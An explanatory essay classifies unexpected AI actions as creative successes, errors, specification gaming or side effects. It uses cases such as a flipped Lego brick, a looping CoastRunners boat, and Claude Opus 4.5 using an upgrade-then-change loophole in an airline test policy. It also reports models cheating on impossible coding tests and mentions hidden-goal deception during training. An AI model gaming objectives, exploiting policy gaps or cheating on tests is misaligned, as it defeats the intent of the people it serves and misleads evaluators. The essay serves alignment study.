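# Unexpected behaviour of capable AI systems: telling creative successes, errors and harmful side effects apart

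## What an unexpected action is, and the kinds it can be

An unexpected action is something an artificial intelligence (AI) system does that its designers or users did not foresee. It may be a better method than anyone had thought of, a plain mistake, or an action that follows the instructions exactly but defeats their purpose. People who confuse these cases tend to fix the wrong thing. More training will correct many mistakes but not a fault in the instructions, and banning everything unforeseen would also rule out the better methods.

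### The brick that turned upside down

A small robotics experiment at the AI company DeepMind illustrates most of the distinctions needed to tell these cases apart. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) set out to teach a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training in which behaviour that earns more of a numerical reward becomes more likely. The system being trained is called an agent, a term for any AI system that acts over many steps, including newer ones that may run code or use software tools. This agent controlled six arm joints and three fingers, and had 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time, for each attempt.

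The obvious way to reward an agent for stacking two bricks is to give it one point for a finished stack and nothing otherwise. The agent never learned the task with that reward alone when both bricks started on the table. Random movement almost never produces a stack, so there was nothing to reinforce. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick and 0.25 for lifting it. While they were working out these rewards, the agent began flipping the brick over. They report that the cause was a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick".

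*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the agent earned reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face. That face is at table level when the brick sits on the table. Picking the brick up raises the face, but so does turning the brick upside down, which is much easier than carrying it to the blue brick and setting it on top.

The stated objective is the goal as the system receives it, whether as a reward function, a suite of tests, a written instruction or a policy. In this case, the objective was to get the red brick's bottom face high. The intended outcome is what the people who set the objective wanted, including everything they never wrote down. Here they wanted the red brick on top of a blue one, right way up. Height was a proxy, a measurable substitute for the intended outcome, as a game score is for skill or passed tests are for working software.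 The proxy was sound only as long as lifting the brick was the only way to raise its bottom face. The published list of rewards contains a similar assumption. The agent gets its grasping reward when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, which the researchers note is possible only if the arm is holding it.

The learning method could teach the task, since the team's final agents stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. Earlier, besides flipping the brick, the agent had at one point not stacked the bricks at all, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Conditions that are obvious in hindsight are easy to leave out of an objective. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller objective here would need to specify that the red brick's top face is above its bottom face and that the bottom face lines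 up with the top of the blue brick.

### Surprise is a fact about the observer

The flip's faults do not depend on whether it surprised anyone. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures by copying, random variation and selection. It defines surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and adds that surprise is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. By that definition, an action can stop being surprising without changing. Anyone who had watched the arm flip the brick once would have expected the next flip, which would still have brought the red brick no nearer to the blue one.

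Two people can also disagree about whether the same result is unexpected. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program used by the physicist Mario Krenn, which assembled virtual experiments from the optical parts in his laboratory to produce complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. Krenn assumed that these parts could yield at most nine dimensions of entanglement, but the program found an arrangement with ten. After days of discussion with his supervisor, he found that it had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he had never come across. A specialist who remembered the older experiment might have been much less surprised, though the arrangement would have been just as valuable.

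Many people have found it odd that a program can surprise the person who wrote it. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered a variant of her claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had done his own calculations in a hurry and then forgotten the assumptions he had made. He also thought the objection rested on the false assumption that someone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

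Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Turing answered a question Lovelace had not asked. A rainbow can surprise someone without originating anything, and a friend's original theorem may not surprise anyone who knows the friend. She seems right, and Turing's own explanation supports her, because a surprise that comes from a careless calculation about voltages reflects on the person who did the calculation. Surprise is a good reason to look at what the machine did, but it is no evidence of whether the result was good.

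Lack of surprise can also mislead. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after it has happened. The brick flip, for example, looks inevitable to a reader who already knows which face the reward measured. Collections of such stories cannot show how often surprises turn out well, because researchers remember and submit the striking ones. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a set of "greatest hits", and Dharna and colleagues curated 26 more.

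### Successes, errors and backfires

A creative success is an unexpected action that achieves the intended outcome without unacceptable consequences. If a cook runs out of cream and thickens the soup with mashed potato, that is a creative success as long as the guests like the soup. Lehman and colleagues use a looser definition, standard in research on creativity, which requires only that something be original and effective. It doesn't specify what the action must be effective at. Flipping the brick was original and very effective at raising the bottom face, so the system didn't lack capability, in the sense of how well it achieves whatever goals it pursues. But the flip wasn't a creative success, because the intended outcome was stacked bricks and it did nothing to achieve that.

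An error is an action that fails to serve the goal the system was pursuing. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a paper on measuring how often AI models cheat, gives the example of a child playing Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The child has heard the rules but sometimes breaks them, which doesn't help a child who is trying to solve the puzzle properly. The Lego arm also made errors. In 4.5 per cent of the final trials it failed to produce a stack and so missed the reward for stacking, whereas the earlier agent's flip had earned a reward.

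An error always presupposes such a standard. Turing similarly separated faults in the machinery from "errors of conclusion", which can arise only once somebody attaches a meaning to the machine's output. A computer that types a false equation has made an error of conclusion, even though its hardware may be working perfectly.

A backfire is an action that meets the stated objective but leaves people worse off than they intended. It can result from specification gaming, where a system meets the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who is rewarded for correct homework, copies a classmate's answers and learns nothing. When the objective is a reward or a score, researchers usually call this reward hacking. A backfire can also result from a side effect, a cost of pursuing an objective that the objective does not mention.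 For example, someone hurrying to deliver a box across a room might succeed but knock over a vase on the way.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates two kinds of unexpected action with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot's reward depends on there being no visible mess, it may throw a cover over the mess or disable its own cameras. The office stays dirty, and a person who checks the floor will find out. If the robot instead breaks a vase because the direct route is faster, the office still gets cleaned, and a check on the cleaning will find nothing wrong. Somebody has to look at parts of the room that the task was not about to discover the broken vase. Amodei and colleagues observe that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so even a tiny gain on the task can be enough to favour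 an action that causes damage.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traces both negative side effects and reward hacking to the objective, and argues that a wrong objective can lead to harm even "in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Backfires are worth separating from errors because they need a different fix. If a robot drops a vase because its grip is poor, it needs a better grip. But if it knocks the vase over because its objective doesn't penalise this, it will keep knocking vases over, however skilled it becomes, until somebody changes the objective.

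These definitions are imprecise, mainly because of the word "unacceptable". Suppose the robot finds a clever new route that halves the cleaning time but leaves faint scuffs on the floor. Whether that is a creative success or a harmful side effect depends on how much the owner minds scuffs. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

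### A spectrum with no agreed dividing line

Krakovna and colleagues place all unexpected solutions on a single spectrum. They put Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts in 2016, at the desirable end and the flipped brick at the undesirable end. They argue that a solution's place depends on how correctly people have specified the task. They add that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

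Taken literally, this claim is too strong at the two ends, since nobody who wanted a stack would accept an upside-down brick. It is easier to defend as a claim about what a test could detect without information about what people wanted. Neither the arm's movements nor the record of rewards shows that the flip is bad. To judge that, an observer has to know the intended outcome, much of which exists only in people's heads. Krakovna and colleagues support their view with examples and a diagram but no measurements. Still, six years later, Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, describe powerful optimisation as "agnostic to human intent" and leave it to human experts to tell a breakthrough from an exploit.

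Whether an unexpected action counts as a success or a failure also depends on the purpose of the person judging it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher who uses Atari games to compare learning algorithms wants to know which algorithm can achieve the objective it is given. For that researcher, an agent that exploits a loophole is a good sign, because it has found a new way to achieve the objective. The same ingenuity is a problem for someone who needs the agent to stack bricks.

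Cases in the middle of the range are the hardest to classify. The AI news site The Decoder describes a test in which Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 played an airline's service agent. A distressed customer with a Basic Economy ticket wanted to move a flight. The airline's policy ruled out changes for that fare, so the expected answer was a refusal. But the policy allowed cabin upgrades on every ticket, so the model proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flight under the new fare's rules. The test marked this as a failure. Anthropic presented it as good problem-solving but conceded that others could see it differently.

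Both sides agree on what the model did, but neither knows the airline's reason for the rule. If the airline wanted holders of cheap tickets to pay more before they could change anything, the upgrade gives the airline the extra money and the customer the flight. If it wanted those bookings to stay fixed, the model found a way round the policy while complying with every sentence of it.

In a test, people can safely leave open what kind of action an agent took, because no real passenger is flying. The Lego arm was also simulated, so the researchers could watch a recording, correct the reward and start again. Outside a test, an agent's action has consequences before anyone has decided what kind of action it was. Amodei and colleagues note that a system in direct control of an industrial process, for example, can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. Dharna and colleagues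 likewise argue that telling productive surprise from dangerous failure becomes critical once systems move from toy problems to banking, commerce or physical machinery.

The real world also contains more that designers haven't considered than a simulation does. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a system that optimises road traffic. Its designers may have assumed, without saying so, that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, but a sufficiently clever agent could find some. They may also have assumed that the agent cannot alter the objective itself, which is reasonable in a sealed simulation but not when the system interacts with people. If the objective is to satisfy drivers' preferences, the system can earn a high reward either by giving good directions or by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. Nudged drivers may report that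 they are perfectly satisfied, so asking them will not reveal which the system did.

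## Questions that sort an unexpected action

Four questions are enough to sort most unexpected actions. It helps to ask them in this order, because each tends to need more information than the last.

1. Did the action meet the stated objective? Anyone with a copy of the objective and a record of events can usually answer this. The flipped Lego brick did meet it.
2. Did it achieve the intended outcome? The record alone may not settle this.
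3. Did it impose a cost that the objective left out? If it did, somebody must also decide whether the people affected can accept the cost.
4. Was it competent pursuit of some goal, or a blunder? That requires a view of what the system was aiming at, which may not be what anyone told it to aim at.

| Met the stated objective? | Achieved the intended outcome? | Unacceptable cost left out? | Competent or a blunder? | Kind of action |
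|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Competent | Creative success |
| No | Yes | No | Competent | Creative success that the objective fails to credit |
| Yes | No | Either | Competent | Backfire by specification gaming |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Competent | Backfire by side effect |
| No | No | Either | Competent | Pursuit of a wrong goal |
| Usually no | Usually no | Either | Blunder | Error |

An objective can fail to credit a success, as when a pupil gets no marks for solving an equation by a method the marker doesn't recognise. Whoever wrote the marking scheme is at fault, and retraining the pupil would make things worse.

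The fourth question matters even when the result is good. Suppose the Lego arm accidentally drops the red brick and it lands squarely on the blue one. The first three questions would all have favourable answers, so a researcher who stopped there would mistake the accident for a new technique.

### Where existing classifications draw the lines

Researchers have been dividing up these cases for about a decade, usually with only one or two of the four questions in mind.

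Amodei and colleagues classify accidents, which they define as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design. They group five research problems by origin. The first two are side effects and reward hacking. The third, scalable supervision, arises when an objective takes too many resources to evaluate often. The remaining two concern the learning process: safe exploration is about harm a system does while trying things out, and distributional shift is about bad behaviour in conditions unlike those it trained in. When the paper came out, Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) described all five as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

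"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguishes reward hacking, such as covering up a mess, from side effects, such as breaking a vase. This distinction matches the one between the second and third questions, and it has held up well. But the paper defines accidents as harmful, so its scheme has no category for beneficial surprises. The scheme is also awkward to apply to a single event because it groups problems by origin. A person who comes home to a broken vase has to find out why it broke before they can classify the breakage. Distributional shift also covers two quite different failures, since a system in unfamiliar conditions may become clumsy, or may stay skilful and do the wrong thing.

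Two years later, in *Building Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind proposed comparing three specifications. The ideal specification is what people wish the system would do. The design specification is what they build it with, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the objective that best describes how the system behaves. For the Lego arm, the ideal specification was a stack, the design specification was a reward for the height of the bottom face, and the revealed specification was to raise the bottom face in the easiest way. The design and revealed specifications matched, so the researchers had to change the reward. If those two had differed, the reward might have been fine, and the researchers would have had to ask what the arm had learned instead.

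This is a good way to locate a fault, but it doesn't separate specification gaming from side effects, because both appear as a gap between the ideal and design specifications. It also has trouble with blunders, because an observer has to infer the revealed specification from behaviour. Taken literally, the behaviour of an arm that sometimes fails to stack the bricks suggests that it sometimes prefers not to stack them. The observer must therefore assume something about a system's competence before inferring its goal. Ortega and colleagues treat failures under disturbance separately, as robustness problems, but this helps only once somebody has decided that a given failure belongs in that category.

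*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains capable in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not want. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training it shared its world with an expert that always took the right route, and it learned that following the expert earned reward. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following and collected negative reward, even though it could observe that the reward was negative.

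That agent fails the first two questions and passes the fourth, because it was good at following the expert but should not have been following it. If its capabilities had failed in the same world, it might have got lost or lost sight of the expert. The rule about the spheres was correct throughout, unlike the Lego arm's reward.

The distinction is less clear in another example from Shah and colleagues. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, in which the model first asks for the unknowns' values. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it still asked a question before answering, such as "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues count this as competent pursuit of a wrong goal, but one could as easily call it a mistake by a model that had seen questions in all ten examples.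 Asking a needless question takes too little skill to make talk of a goal natural, unlike tracking a moving agent through a world.

Shah and colleagues also raise a possibility that no question about a single action can rule out. Two very advanced systems could behave identically throughout training, even though one does what its designers intend and the other hides a different goal because it knows they would penalise it for showing it. All four questions would have the same favourable answers for both systems until training ended. Shah and colleagues had not observed this happening.

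*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from future AI, distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. Harm counts as misalignment if the system knowingly acts against the developer's intent. It counts as a mistake if the system doesn't realise that its action will have harmful consequences the developer did not intend. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

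This scheme groups cases differently from the other classifications. A robot that breaks a vase without knowing that people value vases has made a mistake in Google DeepMind's sense, even though its objective is at fault and more practice at carrying boxes wouldn't help. The scheme is useful for choosing safeguards, because ordinary engineering checks can catch a system that doesn't know it is causing harm, but a system that knows its developer would object may also work around the checks. To apply the scheme, somebody must establish what the system knew. That question hardly makes sense for a simulated arm with a reward for height. It makes more sense for language models that write out their reasoning before they act, and one of those produced the best-documented borderline case.

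### The airline upgrade

Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the company Sierra (2025) introduced a simulated airline desk in *τ-bench*. Anthropic later used an updated version, called τ²-bench, to test Claude Opus 4.5. The agent reads a policy, talks to a customer played by another language model, and works with booking software. A program then compares the bookings database with the one result that the answer key allows. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that only one outcome was possible under the policy. They ran trial conversations and revised the instructions until they were certain that no ambiguity remained.

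*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints the policy, where the two relevant rules appear almost next to each other. One is "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The other is that all reservations "can change cabin without changing the flights". The booking software does not enforce the rules on flight changes, so the agent has to.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, published in November 2025, includes some of the written reasoning in which the model came up with the idea of upgrading first and then changing the flight. The model concluded that this would cost the customer more but was "a legitimate path within the policy". Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the accompanying technical document, describes a second route. The model would cancel a basic economy booking and make a new one for the dates the customer wanted, on the grounds that this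 was not a modification. When one customer needed to travel after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking". According to Anthropic, empathy appeared to drive the behaviour.

Did the upgrade route meet the stated objective? That depends largely on the phrase "without changing the flights". Cao (2026), a researcher at the travel technology company Amadeus, gives two readings of it in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, an audit of the test. On the strict reading, a passenger may change cabin only if the flights stay the same. On the looser reading, the phrase only means that a passenger can change cabin without changing flights. Cao points out that the upgrade complies even on the strict reading, because the flights haven't changed at that point. The policy doesn't specify whether a ticket that began as basic economy still counts as basic economy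 after the upgrade. If it doesn't, the flight change complies too. The route therefore met the stated objective on a defensible reading. The failing score isn't evidence against this, because the agent never sees the answer key.

The fourth question is easier to answer, because the upgrade route was plainly not a blunder, though the score alone doesn't show this. Cao ran models from three other companies on the same test. In one task, a customer with a family emergency asks for a refund, then a flight change, then insurance, and the answer key requires the model to refuse each request. GPT-5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking each tried the upgrade route in one of four attempts and scored zero for it. Mistral-Large-3 never raised the idea. It scored zero in three attempts because it stated a restriction correctly and then violated it, in one case cancelling the reservation after concluding that it was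 ineligible. That is an error like the child's illegal move in Tower of Hanoi. A developer who saw only the zeros would treat a clever workaround and a failure to follow rules as the same problem.

The passenger and the airline could both bear costs that the objective left out. The passenger pays more for the upgrade, but he can decline it. The airline's loss depends on what happens after the flights are changed, when the model could move the passenger back down to the cheaper cabin. Anthropic mentions this step in the system card but not in the announcement. If the airline refunds the difference, the passenger ends up with a changed flight at no extra charge. The most attractive defence of the route, that the airline sells an upgrade and everybody gains, then fails. Anthropic does not report how often the model moved the passenger back down.

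### The case for each verdict

The argument for calling the action a failure is that it defeated the purpose of the rule. Anthropic describes the result in the system card as "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". No company can foresee every combination of its rules, so it relies on staff to notice when a combination defeats one of them. Cao notes that human employees can draw on knowledge of the institution and ask a supervisor, which the agents in these tests mostly cannot. A clerk who does this for one grieving passenger costs an airline very little, but an agent that answers every call could offer the same route to every passenger, which would in effect remove the restriction.

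The solution can be called a creative success because the company chose the policy's wording, and the policy allowed each step on its own. The customer got the flight he needed, and an airline that dislikes the result can add a sentence to its policy. A helpful person at a real airline desk might well do the same. Anthropic took this view in the announcement, calling the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", though it conceded that clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

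The original paper on the test supports this verdict. Yao and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to change a basic economy booking. The agent explains that it can't change the flight but can cancel the booking, which is less than 24 hours old, and make a new one. They present this as the right answer, and use it to show that agents must propose a new solution when the policy rules out the obvious one. An agent that only refused would have failed this example. The parallel is imperfect, because the policy explicitly allows cancellation within 24 hours but doesn't cover what an upgrade does to a fare's restrictions.

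Another task that Cao examined shows a more direct contradiction. A passenger with a basic economy ticket wants to switch to a non-stop flight on the same day and is willing to upgrade if the agent tells him that his ticket is basic economy. The answer key requires the agent to upgrade the cabin and then change the flight, yet the same manoeuvre counts as a failure for the passenger with the family emergency, under identical rules. The models were inconsistent too. Kimi-K2-Thinking treated the ban on changes as still applying after an upgrade in one conversation, and offered the upgrade as a possible way forward in another. Only one of the twelve attempts at the non-stop task earned credit, although all three models had found the upgrade-then-change approach.

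With an answer key like that, a failing score is weak evidence about whether the action was good. Other tasks have faults too. Princeton's *Benchmark* entry on the original airline test lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, including incorrect answer keys and contradictions in the policy. After Anthropic corrected the test, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1 to 87.8 per cent. This rise can't be attributed to the loopholes alone, because the corrections also covered other faults in grading and set-up, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, rose from 63 to 77.9 per cent.

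Cao found that ambiguous rules affected seven tasks and lowered the success rate of GPT-5, the strongest of the three models, the most. GPT-5 succeeded in 64.5 per cent of attempts at the other tasks and 32.1 per cent at these seven, while the gap for each of the other two models was about five percentage points. Cao argues that if the seven tasks were merely difficult, the strongest model's success rate should have fallen least. Seven tasks and three models are too few to establish much, but the pattern is what one would expect if models were sometimes marked wrong under the answer key because they had found more options.

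In the system card, Anthropic gives a third verdict, saying that the model was helpful and that its behaviour "represents a gap between following the letter versus the spirit of instructions". Anthropic published a much more positive announcement alongside it. There, it attributes the failing score to the model helping in a way nobody had anticipated, whereas in the system card it says the graders expected an outright refusal. If the graders had overlooked a valid solution, they should correct the answer key, but if they wanted a refusal, there is a real disagreement about what the rule was for.

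Anthropic's definition of reward hacking doesn't resolve this. It covers workarounds that technically satisfy the requirements of a task without meeting "the full intended spirit", which would include the upgrade route if the airline meant its cheap bookings to stay fixed. But Anthropic is most concerned about models that receive an explicit constraint and decide to ignore it, and here the model searched for actions the constraint allowed.

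The model's response to a change in wording is more informative. When the testers rewrote the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, direct or indirect, the model stopped using the loopholes. This counts against the idea that the model would pursue the customer's wishes whatever the airline wanted. It also places the fault in the stated objective, as with the Lego reward. It doesn't show that the original action was wrong, because obeying a new rule is no evidence of what the old rule meant. Anthropic gives no figures for this check, so it is hard to know how thorough it was.

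A clear statement of intent does not always work either. The same system card reports a test with coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 55 per cent of them with minimal instructions. It still cheated on 35 per cent when the prompt told it not to write code that simply reproduced the expected test answers and asked it to report unreasonable tasks instead. The airline case is a milder problem, however one judges it, because there the model exploited the lack of an instruction rather than breaking a plain one.

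### Whose intention decides

The customer wants a different flight, and the airline wants what its fare rules are meant to protect. The test's designer wants to know whether an agent can follow a policy, and the developer wants a model that passengers find helpful and companies can trust. An action can serve some of these aims and defeat others, so nobody can say whether it achieved "the intended outcome" without first specifying whose intention counts.

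The natural choice is to judge an unexpected action by the intention of whoever set the objective. At an airline desk, that is mainly the airline, which employs the agent and wrote the policy. On this view, the customer also sets an objective, but only by deciding which of the options the airline allows is best. The test author's intention determines what a score is supposed to measure, but not what a real agent should do for a real passenger. The developer's intention matters most when the airline hasn't made its own clear, because the model's training will then largely determine whether it looks for a way round a rule or stops at it.

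The airline is fictional. Yao and colleagues wrote its policy by simplifying the rules of real companies, so there is no manager to ask about the purpose of the basic economy rule. Anyone who grades the model has to guess that purpose, and even careful people reach different answers.

A neighbouring rule lets the agent offer a certificate to a passenger who complains about a delay "and wants to change or cancel the reservation". In one task the passenger wants to do neither, and the original answer key awarded him $150 anyway. *PolicyBank* (2026), a paper on helping agents interpret policies, supports that result. It treats the link between compensation and changing the booking as a defect in the text, because a delay is equally inconvenient for a passenger who keeps his flight. But when Sierra revised the test as τ³-bench in 2026, it made the correct answer no certificate at all. Cao would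 put the stricter version into the policy, so that compensation requires a completed change or cancellation. All of them had the text and plenty of time, and they still disagreed about what the airline wanted, so it would be unreasonable to expect an agent to do better in the middle of a conversation.

In one attempt at this task, GPT-5 interpreted the condition strictly, changed the passenger's flights to satisfy it, and then issued a certificate for exactly $150. The attempt scored zero because the flights had changed.

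Sierra dealt with the upgrade route by changing the customers' instructions. According to Cao, the revised test leaves the policy's wording unchanged. The passenger with the family emergency must now refuse an upgrade under any circumstances, and the passenger who wants the non-stop flight must ask for the upgrade first. Each task now has a clear answer, but the customer's wishes determine it rather than the airline's policy. Cao objects that the policy is as ambiguous as before, so the problem will return with the next customer who is willing to upgrade.

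Cao's alternative is to add a sentence to the policy forbidding the agent to propose an upgrade as a way to unlock a restricted change unless the customer explicitly requests it. That would make the scores consistent, but it is a little odd as a rule for an airline to want. An airline that needs its cheap bookings to stay fixed should refuse the workaround even when a passenger asks for it, while one that is happy to sell flexibility has little reason not to mention it. The rule suits a company that tolerates the workaround but would rather not advertise it. Such companies exist, but nothing in the policy suggests that this airline is one of them.

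A company that deploys an agent can do better than leave it to guess. Anthropic advises writing policies precisely enough to close loopholes, particularly when the aim is to prevent an outcome and not just one method of reaching it. This is sound advice, but following it takes a lot of work. Cao found 15 ambiguities in the airline policy, and the 50 tasks revealed only some of them.

A company can also build the restriction into its software. Cao audited the shop in the same test and found two ambiguities in its policy, neither of which affected any task. Changing an order moves it out of "pending" status, and the software then rejects any further change, so an agent can't combine two permitted steps into a forbidden one. The airline's rules are both more complicated and less strictly enforced, and Cao acknowledges that comparing two policies can't separate those effects.

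The remaining option is to let the agent ask. The simulated desk already has a tool for transferring a customer to a human, and a person with authority over fares could quickly say whether the airline objects. An agent that transferred every doubtful case would be of little use, and each delay would be hard on a passenger who has just lost a relative. But asking the airline once is a small burden when the agent could repeat the workaround for thousands of passengers.

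## How one search process finds both good ideas and exploits

People may disagree about what an unexpected action is worth, as they do over the airline upgrade, but how machines come up with such actions is better understood. Many come from optimisation, a search for whatever scores highest on some measure. In its simplest form, the search repeats four steps:

1. Generate some candidates, such as plans, programs or ways of moving an arm.
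2. Score each candidate with the proxy.
3. Keep the best and discard the rest.
4. Vary the survivors to make new candidates, and return to step 2.

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single agent instead of keeping a list of candidates, but it favours high scores in much the same way. In both cases, what people wanted affects the result only as far as the score reflects it.

This makes optimisation good at finding ideas that people have dismissed. Dharna and colleagues quote Noam Brown, who led the team behind Libratus, a program that beat top poker professionals in 2017. With 100 dollars in the pot, people would usually bet between 25 and 100 dollars, but Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000. Many top players had ignored such bets because they associated them with bad players, who often bet everything for no reason. A search that compares only winnings doesn't exclude a bet because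 of its reputation. Professionals now make these bets much more often. Libratus's designers wanted it to win, so ignoring convention did no harm. If a score is flawed, ignoring convention in the same way lets a search find ways to exploit the flaw.

### Four plans

Suppose a delivery company wants fewer late parcels. It asks a system to search for plans and scores each one by the share of parcels that drivers would record as on time. A plan's true value depends on when parcels actually arrive, which the search cannot measure.

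| Plan | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A: hire another driver | 6 | 6 |
| B: adjust the routes | 5 | 5 |
| C: deliver to shared lockers, which nobody has tried | 9 | 9 |
| D: record parcels as delivered when they leave the depot | 10 | 1 |

A narrow search that reaches only plans A and B picks A. A wider search also reaches C and picks it, which is a creative success. The widest search reaches all four plans and picks D, the worst of them. All three searches use the same rule for choosing. As the search widens, the true value of the chosen plan goes from 6 to 9 to 1, but a manager who watched only the proxy score would see it improve steadily from 6 to 9 to 10.

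Skalse, Howe and colleagues note in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that two earlier teams had published training curves in which the proxy and the true reward first rose together, and then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

The company would not have found the problem by testing the proxy on familiar plans, because the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 1 across A, B and C. Adding D lowers the correlation to about −0.23.

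Banning every untried plan would protect the company from D, but it would also rule out C. It would be better to repair the scorer, for example by asking customers when their parcels arrived. If D then scores 2, even the widest search picks C. The search can still find new plans as freely as before, and the one that scores best is now a good one.

Repairs like this sometimes work. Dharna and colleagues report that Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red and, to encourage it to explore, rewarded it for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. The agent stayed in the starting town instead, where animated water and flowers kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

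However, a repair removes only the exploit it was made for. In the strategy game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents let the shields recover in order to damage them again. After the researchers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator. The delivery company might likewise discover another exploit, plan E.

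### The boat that never finished

A well-known example of an agent exploiting a score comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI trained an agent to maximise the score, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

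The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, without finishing the race.

Points are a reasonable measure of how well people play, because people trying to win the race hit targets on the way. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent probably wouldn't have gone in circles if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or the course hadn't included a lagoon. The exploit therefore depended on the map as well as the scoring rule, so nobody could have found it by reading the scoring rule alone.

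Researchers often describe such cases with Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It is a useful slogan but too strong if taken literally. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, notes that some proxies never become harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce true performance. In the delivery example, widening the search from two plans to three helped.

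*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the proxy score as the true value plus an error. A candidate can rank highest because it is very good or because the error in its favour is very large. If extremely good candidates are more common than extremely large errors, optimising the proxy remains useful however far it goes. As large errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then makes the chosen candidates worse.

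For any real task, designers rarely know in advance whether the top of the ranking contains more plans like C or more like D. They have some reason to worry when the scorer is a trained model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that such a scorer is least reliable on outputs unlike those in its training data, and that strong optimisation pushes a system towards those outputs.

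### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues asked when raising a proxy reward could lower the true reward. They compared policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. They call a proxy hackable with respect to the true reward if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no switch can do this, the proxy is unhackable, though it may still give two policies equal scores when one has a higher true reward.

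The delivery company's original scorer is hackable because it ranks D above A. The repaired scorer ranks all four plans in the correct order (C, A, B, D), so it is unhackable on these plans.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is really worth 1 point. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but a worse result never scores higher than a better one. A proxy that gives a point for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave details out as long as together they matter no more than any single detail the proxy includes.

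Even the unhackable proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and does nothing else, earns half a point on average under both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans the kitchen earns nothing under the proxy but a full point under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the worse robot higher.

This is an instance of a general result. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include a randomised policy and every slight variation on it, then an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equally.

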